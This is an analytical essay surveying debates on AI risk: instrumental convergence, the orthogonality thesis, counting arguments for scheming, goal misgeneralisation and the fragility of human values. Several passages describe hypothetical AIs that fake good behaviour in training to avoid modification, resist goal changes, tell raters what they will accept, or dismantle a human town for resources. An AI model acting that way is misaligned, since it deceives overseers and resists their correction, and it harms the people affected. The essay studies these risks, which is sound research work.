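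Bostrom called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His version is more cautious than Omohundro's. The argument for self-preservation applies only if the agent's goal extends some way into the future. A robot that cared only about the current game would have little reason to disable a switch that nobody would touch until the game ended. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists further exceptions, including an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

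These exceptions raise the problem of measure again, because "almost all goals" is no more definite than "almost all minds". An instruction to use as few resources as possible is about as short as one to make as many paperclips as possible, so weighting goals by simplicity would not make the first negligible. Still, one has to look for such exceptions, and most open-ended goals that come to mind would be easier to achieve with more matter and energy.

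Omohundro's argument has a bigger gap when applied to a random mind, because he was discussing systems that pursue goals, while a mind picked from all possible minds might not pursue anything consistently. His argument does cover moderately inconsistent systems. An agent that preferred Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would waste time and energy driving in circles, so if it could improve itself, it would have a reason to get rid of those preferences. But it would have that reason only if it already wanted something steadily enough to count the driving as waste. A thoroughly incoherent mind could be indifferent to humans and no danger to them. It might also be too incompetent to count as an AGI, in which case the premise should refer to random *capable* minds. That would improve the argument, but it would also exclude a large part of the space of possible minds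 before picking one.

### Does intelligence bring empathy?

Goertzel doubted the premise because great intelligence might bring empathy with it. In the 2010 text that IEET republished, he called the relation between "breadth of intelligence and depth of empathy" a subtle issue that nobody fully understood yet. He was still linking intelligence with compassion in 2025. The usual reply is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it wants for its own sake.

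Bostrom's argument depends heavily on his definition of intelligence, which was roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. A program that searches for good plans can do so for any goal. If you replaced the chess robot's goal with curing cancer, its planning would be just as useful.

Bostrom argued that a mind could be brilliant at planning and still lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. He was replying to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and be moved by them to act well. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. We may want to call him irrational, but he could still be extremely good at planning how to get what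 he prefers.

Armstrong mentioned a more ambitious argument from the philosopher Alan Gewirth, which András Kornai has applied to AI. According to Gewirth, any agent needs freedom and well-being to act, so it must claim a right to them, and it would contradict itself if it denied other agents the same right. The weak point is the step from needing something to claiming a right to it. A chess robot can recognise that it needs electricity and take it from a hospital without contradicting itself, because it can do so without thinking that anybody owes it electricity.

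Armstrong defended the orthogonality thesis but thought it was false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal took five planets' worth of material to write down could hardly function. He therefore defended the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any final goal, apart from goals like these. To deny this, you would have to believe that there is some other goal no efficient agent in the real world could have, and that a human society that badly wanted to design an agent with that goal would fail even with a million years and huge resources. This is very hard to believe about a goal like making paperclips.

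But Goertzel was talking about what intelligence *tends* to bring. Some tall people weigh very little and some short people weigh a lot, but tall people still tend to be heavier. Likewise, most highly intelligent minds could be kind even if every combination of intelligence and empathy were possible. Bostrom noted that his thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. The thesis refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees kindness, which Goertzel had not made.

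Another weakness of his suggestion is that the tendency would need a cause. One Less Wrong reader suggested that intelligence and empathy go together in Earth's animals because natural selection produced both, and pointed out that we are not using natural selection to build an AI. Another found it easy to believe that social animals need empathy almost as much as eyesight, but saw no reason for them to feel it toward creatures their ancestors had never dealt with, or for an engineered mind to have it at all.

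Goertzel could answer that his AGI toddlers would grow up among people. If that made them empathetic, the empathy would come from their upbringing, not their intelligence, and a mind picked at random has had no upbringing.

Armstrong's examples of great scientists also give no support to the idea that the cleverest people are the kindest. They range from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton. The list is hand-picked and covers only one species, so it has little bearing on minds far above the human level.

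Omohundro's argument also gives a reason to doubt that an indifferent AGI would become kind as it grew more intelligent. An agent that loves books has a strong reason to avoid acquiring the goal of burning them, since it would then act against what it now wants. Similarly, a sand-counting AGI that foresaw itself coming to care about humans would expect to count less sand, and so would have a reason to stop the change. Bostrom described some exceptions, such as an agent that already wants to become compassionate, but a mind with that wish is unusual to begin with.

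### Would an AGI gain by cooperating?

An AGI might treat people well without caring about them. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered whether a highly intelligent AI might find benevolence useful, develop a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argued that we could not count on any of these unless we deliberately designed for it. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reported on a talk by Joshua Fox two days after Goertzel's post appeared. Fox observed that people are benevolent for practical reasons when others can monitor, punish and reward them, and that we may be unable to do this to a superintelligence.

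In the Less Wrong thread, one reader argued that punishment was irrelevant because intelligence beyond a certain level requires empathy. An AGI without empathy, the reader said, would miss potentially endless gains from cooperating with humans. Asked how much empathy they had for an *E. coli* bacterium, the reader said none, because nobody can play a mutually beneficial game with a bacterium. The worry is that an AGI might lack empathy for humans for the same reason.

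Others offered human psychopaths as a counterexample, since they seem to do well enough without empathy. The reader answered that psychopaths are neither intelligent enough nor long-lived enough to suffer from the opportunities they miss. Another participant said that society makes no effort to get rid of psychopaths who understand that cooperation is in their own interest. If so, an agent can cooperate without empathy, and we should expect it to stop when cooperation no longer benefits it.

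The economic argument that an AGI would keep trading with humans rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in a day an AGI can make 1,000 computer chips or mine 1,000 tonnes of ore, while a human town can make 1 chip or mine 10 tonnes. For each tonne the AGI mines, it makes one fewer chip. If it instead buys the town's 10 tonnes for 5 chips, it ends up with 5 more chips a day than if it had mined that ore itself. The town gets 5 chips for a day's work that would otherwise have produced 1.

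Several readers replied that the principle assumes the AGI's only alternative to trading is to leave the town alone. The AGI could also take the town apart and build something more useful from the land and materials. If it could build machines there that mined 20 tonnes a day at no running cost, it would gain 20 chips a day, 15 more than from the trade. If the conversion cost 100 chips, the AGI would recover them within a week. One reader remarked that an unfriendly AI would value their body more than their wholehearted support. Another pointed out that the AGI might not trade even without this option. If placing orders with slow-thinking humans and waiting for the results cost it more than 5 chips a day, it would do better to mine the ore itself.

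The reply about conversion is correct, but it depends on conversion requiring few chips. If the town could defend itself so well that taking it apart required a million chips, the AGI would need about 180 years to recover them, and humans would be fairly safe from an impatient AGI. A patient AGI would have more reason to convert the town, because the machines keep mining every day afterwards, unless it expected humans to become much more productive. The reader who defended cooperation had assumed a very patient AGI, which would give up a modest short-term gain for endless trade, but the gain from conversion is not short-term.

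Cooperation has a better chance while the AGI is still weak. Bostrom noted that an agent may lose good deals if potential partners cannot trust it, and that it might therefore make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify this. An AGI that needed human help for ten years might sincerely bind itself to treat people well afterward. This would work only if people could inspect the AGI's goals well enough to spot a fake promise, and if the AGI needed their help when it made the promise. An AGI that could replace its human suppliers within a week would have little reason to promise them anything.

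## Are the minds people build anything like a random pick?

The phrase "drawn from" in Goertzel's summary implies that building a mind is something like picking one at random. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrated the weakness of such reasoning with an example he heard from Ben Garfinkel. Almost every arrangement of car parts fails to be a car, but this does not make a car very difficult to build, because people choose the arrangement deliberately.

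### How builders narrow the choice

The most capable AI systems today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called parameters. Developers start with random parameters and adjust them in small steps, usually with a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step makes small changes calculated to reduce the network's errors on a handful of training examples.

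A network with random parameters is about as close as anyone comes to drawing a mind at random, and segyges points out that it outputs white noise or nothing. Its useful abilities come from training, and developers choose what to train it on. Most of their data comes from people, and each new system tends to resemble earlier ones that researchers have already studied. segyges argues that it would be harder to make something reasonably intelligent without teaching it a lot about human values, because you would have to start by leaving out all of language. Carlsmith suggested in a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, that early training on a vast amount of human writing may give AIs some human-like traits.

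These points rule out a literal random draw. They don't show that training leads to a mind that cares about people, because knowing what people value is different from valuing it. A con artist, for example, has to understand what his victims care about. Even if a network that understands people needs only a few more bits of information to make it aim at giving them what they want, it may need no more than that to make it aim at convincing them that they have it.

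### Many motives for the same behaviour

The best reply to the car example is that a factory can test most of what a driver needs from a car, whereas an AI's behaviour in training is only a sample of what it might do later. Many different motives could produce the same sample. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than …*, from the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an AI that learns to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like red barns, or it might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from the owner. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would most likely end up with a mixture of many such preferences. Each preference leads to a red barn in training, but a much smarter AI might act on them in very different ways.

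This is a better argument than the one about random minds because it allows for training. Suppose there are 1,000 possible motives, 990 of which would lead the AI to do something other than paint the barn. Training eliminates those and leaves ten, one of which is the motive the owner wanted. The chance of getting the right motive has risen from 0.001 to 0.1, which is still low. But the 0.1 assumes that the remaining ten motives are equally likely. If training were nine times as likely to produce the right one as any particular wrong one, the chance would be 0.5.

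Yudkowsky and Soares support their argument with human evolution, a real case of a process that selected for one result and produced creatures that want other things. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to reproduce, and they did, but most people today do not want as many children as possible. When sperm and egg banks made it possible to have hundreds of offspring, people did not rush to use them.

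The comparison has an important limit, though, because natural selection could not check what our ancestors wanted. They never had access to a sperm bank, where wanting descendants and wanting sex would have led to different behaviour. Developers can look for situations where two motives diverge like this and put them into the training data. The evolutionary example is therefore most worrying for situations that developers cannot foresee or stage, such as an AI's first real opportunity to take power.

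Carlsmith offered another response to the book in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. If the good behaviour of present AIs comes from a tangle of strange drives, then such tangles can behave fairly well in new situations, and perhaps they will in more powerful systems too. Image classifiers are a partial precedent. Altered pictures that would not fool a person can fool them, which suggests that they don't see as we do, but they still classify most new photographs correctly. This gives some reassurance about ordinary new situations, but less about situations that only a very powerful AI could be in, because no present system has been in one.

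segyges regards MIRI's whole position as a counting argument, which means an inference from "more of the possibilities are bad than good" to "a bad one is likely". He compares it to the creationist argument that proteins could not have evolved because nearly all possible proteins are useless. The comparison fits the claims about a random mind very well. It fits the barn example less well, since Yudkowsky and Soares there count only the motives that survive selection. They are still counting, however, and they still need a reason to think that the more numerous motives are the more likely ones.

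### The counting argument for scheming

Carlsmith carefully applied this reasoning to one bad outcome, which he called scheming. A scheming AI performs well in training because it expects this to help it, or other AIs, gain power later. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for an AI that is somewhat more capable than a human, pursues goals coherently, understands that it is in training, and was trained by the usual methods on long, realistic tasks.

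In his example, developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during a training session. An AI would do well if it wanted gold coins in that session, something very closely correlated with them, or the reward itself, which are all fairly specific goals. An AI would also do well if it wanted as many paperclips as possible over all of time, and realised that collecting coins now would keep the developers from changing it before it could start making paperclips. The same plan would work for an AI with almost any other long-run goal, such as staples or happiness. Many more scheming goals than non-scheming goals therefore lead to high reward, so we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

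Carlsmith called this the strict counting argument, and he did not accept it as it stands. It treats every individual AI as equally likely, although training might favour one whole class over another. He compared this with guessing where a man called Bob went for dinner in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If Bob picked a restaurant at random, there is a 91% chance that he went to a Chinese one. If he picked a cuisine first, and we know nothing about his tastes, one in three may be a more sensible estimate. Carlsmith thought the number of restaurants still had some bearing on the answer, but he could not say exactly how much.

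He relied instead on what he called the hazy counting argument. An AI could apparently become a schemer in many ways and still do well in training, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would not produce one. He described this argument as unprincipled and informal, but said it was the one that moved him.

Carlsmith also showed how quickly training could overcome a bad starting ratio. Suppose there are 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming one, which is about 10^30 to one. If each step of training can halve the number of goals still in play, then training can make up for this ratio in about 100 steps, and a very large network may go through more than a million. (He made up the ratio, and took the million from an informal conversation.)

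The halving helps only if something about the bad goals makes training less likely to produce them. Suppose there are 1,024 bad goals and one good one. If each test eliminates half of the remaining bad goals, ten tests leave one bad goal and one good one, which makes the odds even. But if 500 of the bad goals would lead the AI to pass every test because it knows what the testers want to see, no number of tests will get the odds below 500 to one. Scheming goals are of this kind, so tests alone cannot offset how far bad goals outnumber good ones.

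Training could still disfavour schemers because scheming takes extra reasoning. A schemer has to work out that performing well serves its long-term plan, and keep checking whether it is time to stop cooperating, which uses computation that could have gone into the task. Developers might be able to increase this disadvantage, for instance by giving AIs less time to think. An AI also cannot scheme before it understands that it is in training, and until then training will penalise any goal that makes it perform worse. However, a schemer can have a simpler goal than an AI that has to want exactly the right thing. Carlsmith guessed that the extra reasoning hurts a schemer substantially more than the simpler goal helps it.

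### An argument that networks cannot learn

In February 2024, Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* replied with a parody of the strict counting argument. A network overfits when it gets its training examples right but does badly on new ones. To do well on new examples, a network must follow a fairly specific rule, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything on them. There are therefore many more ways to overfit than to generalise, so by the same reasoning we should expect networks to overfit nearly always.

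They illustrated this with an experiment in which a network learned to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, which leaves 19,999^99,999,008 ways of answering the remaining problems. The share of these that gets more than half of the problems right is so small that standard high-precision software rounds it to zero. Yet networks do learn to add numbers they have not seen.

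Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues as evidence that real networks can represent badly overfitted rules, even though ordinary training avoids them. The researchers searched for bad networks by rewarding them for failing on a separate set of examples, and found many. These networks were almost perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on new examples, even though bad networks lay close to its path.

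### Seven switches and a light

A smaller example shows what the count leaves out. A panel with seven on-off switches has 2^7 = 128 positions. Suppose a hidden rule determines whether a light is on in each position. There are 2^128 possible rules (known as Boolean functions), or about 3.4 × 10^38.

Someone now shows you what the light does in 64 of the 128 positions. That leaves 2^64 possible rules, about 18 billion billion. For any position you have not seen, the light is on under exactly half of these rules. If you picked a rule at random, you would get 32 of the other 64 positions right on average, which is no better than tossing a coin. Only about one rule in 220 billion gets 58 or more right. But if the light was on in those first 64 positions exactly when the first switch was on, you would guess that the same pattern holds in the other 64.

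Neural networks have a similar tendency. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven on-off inputs, two layers of 40 units each and one on-off output. Before any training, they chose its parameters at random, up to ten billion times, and recorded which of the 2^128 possible rules the network followed each time. If every rule had been equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. Instead, some rules came up repeatedly, and the common ones were simple. The researchers measured simplicity mainly by how far the list of 128 outputs can be compressed, and other measures gave similar results.

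They fitted a formula to the frequencies, in which the rule with rank *r* has probability 1/(*r* × ln 2^128). According to this formula, the most common rule comes up about once in 89 draws. If all rules were equally likely, it would come up once in 3.4 × 10^38 draws. If the formula holds for every rank, which nobody could check directly, the most common rule is about 39 orders of magnitude more likely than the rarest.

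The bias arises because very different parameter settings can produce the same rule. For example, if the last step of the network adds a large enough number to the output, the light is always on, whatever most of the other parameters are. An enormous number of settings produce this "always on" rule. A complicated rule needs many parameters to have the right values, so far fewer settings produce it.

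When Valle Pérez and colleagues did train the network, it made few errors on new inputs if the target rule was simple and more errors as the target became more complex. It did badly on random targets, as any method would, because 64 outputs of a random rule contain no information about the other 64. Every learning method gets half of the unseen outputs right when averaged over all 2^128 possible targets. The bias towards simple rules is useful because most rules people want networks to learn are much simpler than random ones.

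Random parameters are different from trained ones, so SGD might have added a large bias of its own. To find out, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained between 10,000 and a million networks in each of their settings. They gave every network a different random start and trained it until it made no mistakes on the training examples. Then they counted how often each pattern of answers on a test set occurred. They compared these frequencies with an estimate of how often the same patterns would occur if one kept choosing parameters at random and threw away every network that got a training example wrong. (Actually doing this would have taken far too long, so they used a mathematical approximation that works for wide networks.)

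The two sets of frequencies agreed closely for several types of network and for tasks such as sorting images of digits, sorting images of clothing, and judging film reviews. The estimated probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and networks that did well on new examples dominated both sets. Mingard and colleagues concluded that most of the bias comes from the structure of the network, with smaller effects from the details of training.

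One reader objected to Belrose and Pope that networks generalise today only because researchers spent years developing regularisation techniques, which discourage overfitting. Similarly, the reader argued, the first networks capable of scheming might scheme until researchers had put in comparable work. But Valle Pérez and colleagues cited earlier experiments in which networks generalised well without the usual regularisation techniques, and others in which they did so without gradient descent. This weakens the analogy with overfitting, though researchers may still have to work hard to prevent scheming for other reasons.

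These experiments are several years old and used small networks on tasks with two possible answers. They show clearly that counting possible rules can be a very poor way to predict what training produces, but they did not measure the networks' goals.

### Counting settings instead of rules

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had made counting arguments himself, replied that Belrose and Pope had made a subtle but basic mathematical mistake. He argued that they should count parameter settings, not rules, because a large share of the settings can produce the same simple rule. Counting settings correctly predicts that networks will generalise, so the parody does not refute this kind of counting argument.

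But this argument for scheming requires knowing what share of the settings that do well in training belong to schemers, and nobody has an estimate. Mingard and colleagues could approximate the probabilities of particular answers on a test set, but no one knows how to do the same for wanting paperclips and waiting for a chance to act on it in a network with a trillion parameters. The parody doesn't refute the corrected argument, but the corrected argument lacks the count that made the original persuasive.

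A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* offered a reason to expect the share to be large. The reader argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of looking at the same thing. "The goal is" is a shorter description than "the goal is helpfulness", and if the description stops after "is", whatever happens to fill the blank becomes the goal. If the blank has room for 20 bits, there are about a million ways to fill it. If nearly all of them would lead a sufficiently capable AI to scheme and do well in training, only a tiny fraction of the successful AIs would have the goal the developers intended.

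Another participant had objected that deception is more complicated than honesty because it takes long-term planning. The reader accepted this for weak networks, but replied that we already assume a powerful AGI can plan and deceive, so we can't count the difficulty of acquiring these abilities against scheming. This is right about the abilities, but using them all the time would still take effort, which the reader agreed was some evidence against scheming, though possibly very little.

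The larger problem is the assumption that an AI will have a separate slot for a goal, attached to a general-purpose planner that will pursue whatever the slot contains. Belrose and Pope denied this. Such a planner would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal in case the goal changes, and networks usually perform better when developers train the whole network for its task. They expected an AI to learn many habits that different contexts trigger, and they regarded its "goal" as a label people put on the resulting behaviour. If they are right, there is no slot for training to fill with an arbitrary goal.

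Carlsmith replied that explicit goals sometimes explain behaviour. Someone who buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there has represented the goal and worked out how to achieve it, and an AI that reasons like this has goals in a fairly strong sense. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AIs had goals only in a loose sense. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, thought that people would deliberately design AIs to pursue goals anyway. That seems likely for an AGI, since someone who wants a machine to run a business will want it to keep working towards profits when circumstances change. But designers who build in a goal choose its content, so the argument about random filling applies less to the goals they intend than to the ones they overlook.

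### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope traced the mistake in counting arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing is known to favour one over another. The rule works for dice because people make them so that each side comes up equally often. It also gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, if the only two are "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a 50% chance of happening.

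*counting arguments in ai safety*, a Less Wrong post from May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox as an example. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle. The probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how you choose the chord. It is 1/3 if you choose both ends at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random from inside the circle. A "random goal", like a random chord or a random mind, is indefinite until someone chooses a measure, which sets how likely each possibility is to be picked.

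Abandoning the principle altogether would go too far. Carlsmith asked how Belrose and Pope would handle a murder in a town of 1,000 people when all you know is that one of them did it. You would surely give any particular resident a probability of roughly one in 1,000, although nobody designed the town to make murderers equally likely. He also returned to Bob, whose town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. If you learn that Bob went golfing last week, you know that counting cinemas was a poor way to predict his leisure activities, but you learn little about where he eats. Similarly, Carlsmith thought it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had trained a network, and that discovering that networks generalise did not settle the question of scheming.

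Carlsmith then asked which property of generalising networks schemers are supposed to lack. Belrose and Pope might say that training favours networks that behave consistently on old and new examples. But a schemer is also consistent in a sense, because it pursues the same long-term goal during and after training. If the favoured property is simplicity, schemers may have that too. Carlsmith wanted to hear of a property that would make schemers less likely, and said he would happily give counting less weight if there were good evidence about which goals training favours.

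The parody shows that having more members does not make a class likely, but Carlsmith seems right that the probability of scheming still depends on other evidence. Belrose and Pope nevertheless concluded that the chance of AIs spontaneously becoming schemers was perhaps 0.1% or less. They briefly offered some positive evidence, including that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape. This is relevant but far too little to support odds of a thousand to one. Barnett agreed that the strict argument was very weak and the hazy one weak, but rejected the 0.1% figure. He thought developers might directly reward scheming by mistake, a concern that does not rely on counting.

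The discussion under the 2026 post covered similar ground and ended closer to agreement. One commenter conceded that there is no uniquely correct way to assign probabilities to goals, but argued that almost any method gives friendly goals a tiny share of the probability unless it builds in a preference for them. The post's author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments", and replied that hardly any of the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Yet intelligent animals with legs are common, because natural selection often favours legs.

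The same commenter illustrated a pessimist's view with the first numbers that came to mind, so readers shouldn't treat them as estimates. The chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly might be one in 10^9999. After training on human data it might average around 20%, and after further training around 50%. Even for someone who believes in the initial count, nearly all of the answer comes from what training does, as the commenter said. The post's author agreed that counting should provide some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how developers really train AIs.

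### The agent that ran past the coin

Researchers have also seen networks learn the wrong goal. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* described an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent playing a simple video game got a reward for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right rather than to collect it. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers did not intend.

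The result supports Yudkowsky and Soares. "Go right" and "get the coin" led to the same behaviour in training, so both earned the same rewards, and the agent learned the wrong one. But when the researchers moved the coin to random places in just a couple of percent of the training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin.

The reader thought the success of this fix was as important as the original failure. A vast number of strange rules would fit the new training levels and still fail elsewhere. For example, an agent could go for the coin only in positions that had come up in training, and head right in all others. If counting such rules predicted the outcome well, moving the coin a few times should have achieved very little. The fix worked because the strange rules are more complicated than "get the coin".

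Simplicity explains the original failure too. Suppose "go right" takes 10 bits to describe and "get the coin" takes 14. If each extra bit halves a rule's weight, as it does under the simplicity weighting of possible minds, "go right" is 16 times as likely while both rules fit the training levels perfectly. Now suppose there are 10,000 levels and the coin is somewhere else in 200 of them. An agent that always goes right will miss many of those 200 coins, so "go right" no longer fits the training levels, and being four bits shorter doesn't make up for that.

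A participant in the same discussion doubted that this would carry over to the values we want an AGI to have. The participant thought that, among the goals that do well in training and that networks tend to learn, those that generalise in unwanted ways vastly outweigh the others. The reader asked why the same reasoning would not rule out everything that people already do with neural networks. For example, AI assistants given examples of following instructions in English can also follow instructions in other languages. The participant's claim might be true of human values and false of languages, but it would need evidence specific to values, which counting the possible goals cannot provide.

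The coin agent is also no evidence about AIs that understand their own training. It could not have worked out that its developers were watching where it went, let alone have collected coins so that it would be free to go right later. An agent that could do this would collect the coin wherever the developers put it, so moving the coin would not show which of the two goals it had. The reader who had defended the counting argument for scheming accepted that agents like the coin agent were far from capable of this. The experiment is therefore good evidence about mistakes that show up in behaviour, but very little evidence about deliberate deception.

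### Simple goals and intended goals

The bias towards simple rules makes it much less likely that training will produce an arbitrary goal. But the simplest goal that fits the training data may still not be the one the developers had in mind, as the reader who cited the coin experiment also acknowledged. An AGI's developers would be more likely to get the goal they wanted if it were simple, or if their training data ruled out everything simpler, than if a simpler goal did just as well in every situation they had thought of.

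Training data can even favor a goal other than the intended one. Suppose developers want an assistant to learn to tell the truth, so they reward it whenever human raters mark its answer as correct. It could instead learn to say whatever the raters will accept. The two goals lead to the same answers as long as the raters make no mistakes. But if the raters are wrong about 200 questions out of 10,000, an assistant that always tells the truth loses the reward on those 200, while one that says what the raters will accept earns it on all 10,000.

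The 200 mistakes steer the assistant away from the goal its developers wanted, whereas in the coin experiment 200 unusual levels would be enough to steer the agent towards the intended goal. The researchers could easily move the coin because they knew which two goals they had to tell apart. Developers who don't know which 200 answers are wrong can't correct them, and if they trust their raters, they may not realise that any are wrong.

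## If builders aim at human values and miss slightly, is the result lethal?

A careful builder would at least aim at human values and might get most of them right. That may not be enough if human value is complex and fragile, which is the second premise on Goertzel's list. The premise comes from Yudkowsky, who argued for it in the January 2009 blog post *Value is Fragile*. He wrote that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". (Metamorals are the standards people use to judge and revise their morals.) He did not defend the claim in full because he thought he would have to go back through 75% of his posts to do so.

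### Complexity and fragility

The complexity claim is that no short set of rules can sum up what people care about. LessWrong's *Complexity of Value* puts this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people seem to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. His list is open-ended, finishing with "etc.", which makes it hard to turn into a program.

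The fragility claim is that losing even a small part of human values could lead to a future most of us would find unacceptable. LessWrong compares this to dialing nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which does not connect you to someone who is 90% similar to your friend.

Complexity does not imply fragility. A detailed photograph of a forest takes millions of bits to describe, but changing one pixel in a thousand doesn't spoil it. A phone number takes only about 33 bits, yet one wrong digit makes it useless. Goertzel agreed that human values are very complicated, but he could still doubt that they are fragile.

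### A future without boredom

Yudkowsky's main example is boredom, meaning our desire not to do the same thing over and over. He imagined a mind with almost all human values except this one. It finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. Another example is a mind that wants the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels as if it has made a great discovery or helped a friend, but it has done neither. His last example is a mind that makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. He said he did not know whether such a mind was possible.

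He claimed that more than one omission would be this bad, not that every omission would be. In a related post, *In Praise of Boredom*, he put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of values whose loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value. He added that we might even want to be friends with aliens who had evolved only the few things on that list.

The chance of success depends heavily on how many values are essential. Suppose builders have a 95% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance of getting them all right is then about 86% (0.95^3) with three essential values and about 0.6% with 100. Yudkowsky's short list is more encouraging than his slogan, though each item on it may be complicated. For example, people who hate repetition do not get bored with breathing.

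Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would find endless repetition pointless only if its values already made it seem so. Some Less Wrong readers had a better objection than pointlessness, which was that boredom is useful. An agent that keeps doing the same thing may never find a better way of reaching its goal, so almost any capable agent should want to explore.

Yudkowsky agreed that such an agent would explore, but only as much as its goal required. Suppose it has a million days and 1,000 experiences to choose from. It can try each one for a day, which takes 0.1% of its time, and spend the other 999,000 days on the best one. A human would want variety even after finding the best. One reader replied that exploration would never end so quickly, because a task like expanding through the galaxy keeps raising new problems. This seems right about the agent's work, but the agent might still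 use everything it gained from that work to produce copies of one experience.

Another reader thought competition would preserve boredom in AGIs. Parrots, dogs and humans suffer from it, while spiders and most fish seem not to, and the reader suggested that boredom goes with long lives, changing surroundings and a need to learn. If many AGIs had to compete, those that stopped learning would lose. Yudkowsky's example assumes a single AGI with no rivals, which a hard takeoff might produce, so the fragility premise partly depends on the takeoff premise. But competition favours whatever helps a mind win, which could include curiosity, and there is less reason to think it would include sympathy for humans who cannot compete.

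### Values that drift and values that are wrong from the start

Goertzel thought human value was fairly robust because it has changed a great deal and already takes several forms. History gives his view some support. A European from 1500 would probably find many of our values shocking, but few of us think the changes since then have made life worthless.

The change in people's values after 1500 is not a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim. He wrote that he would be happy with a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he could not begin to understand, and that this is what the future looks like if things go *right*. The people whose values changed after 1500 could still get bored, enjoy things and care about their friends, and they used those values to judge the changes. As far as anyone knows, no society has lost boredom, so there is no historical evidence of what would happen if one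 did.

Human societies also limit the damage a mistaken value can do. A ruler who cares nothing for music may ban it, but people will still sing in private, and the ruler will eventually die. Yudkowsky worried about an error in the goals of an optimiser that is far more powerful than everyone else and has no successor with different tastes. Such an agent would also have a reason to protect its goals from change, as Omohundro had argued.

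The two men were partly talking about different things. Goertzel's reply is about drift, but an AGI with stable values could still have the wrong ones. The main difficulty, as one of his Less Wrong critics had objected, was getting the values into a machine at all.

Goertzel's point about the many forms of human value is more useful than his point about change. If a Buddhist monk, a Brazilian footballer and a Victorian engineer could each have shaped a future worth living in, then builders can aim for a region of values that includes all three rather than one exact set. Yudkowsky could accept this and reply that the region is still tiny compared with the space of possible goals, and that every set of values in it includes boredom.

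Yudkowsky and Goertzel were also closer on method than the dispute suggests. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, a paper for an AGI conference, Yudkowsky (2011) argued that the problem was solvable, but not by any simple design. He recommended that an AGI learn human values in detail and inherit them as a starting point for further reflection. Goertzel also wanted an AGI to learn values from people, but he disliked Yudkowsky's more specific proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. In the post that IEET republished, he called it "incredibly infeasible" and mentioned his own alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition, which he admitted might also fail.

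### A model of the missing value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) expresses the fragility argument mathematically. In its model, a human cares about *L* attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy, or stand-in goal, that includes only *J* of them, where *J* is less than *L*. More of any attribute is always better for the human, but every attribute uses up some shared limited resource, so the robot cannot increase all of them forever. Each attribute also has a minimum. The robot keeps raising its proxy score until it gets as close as possible to the best achievable score.

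They proved that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could still reduce a missing attribute a little and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes. This result does not depend on the robot being hostile to the missing attribute or on how good its optimisation method is.

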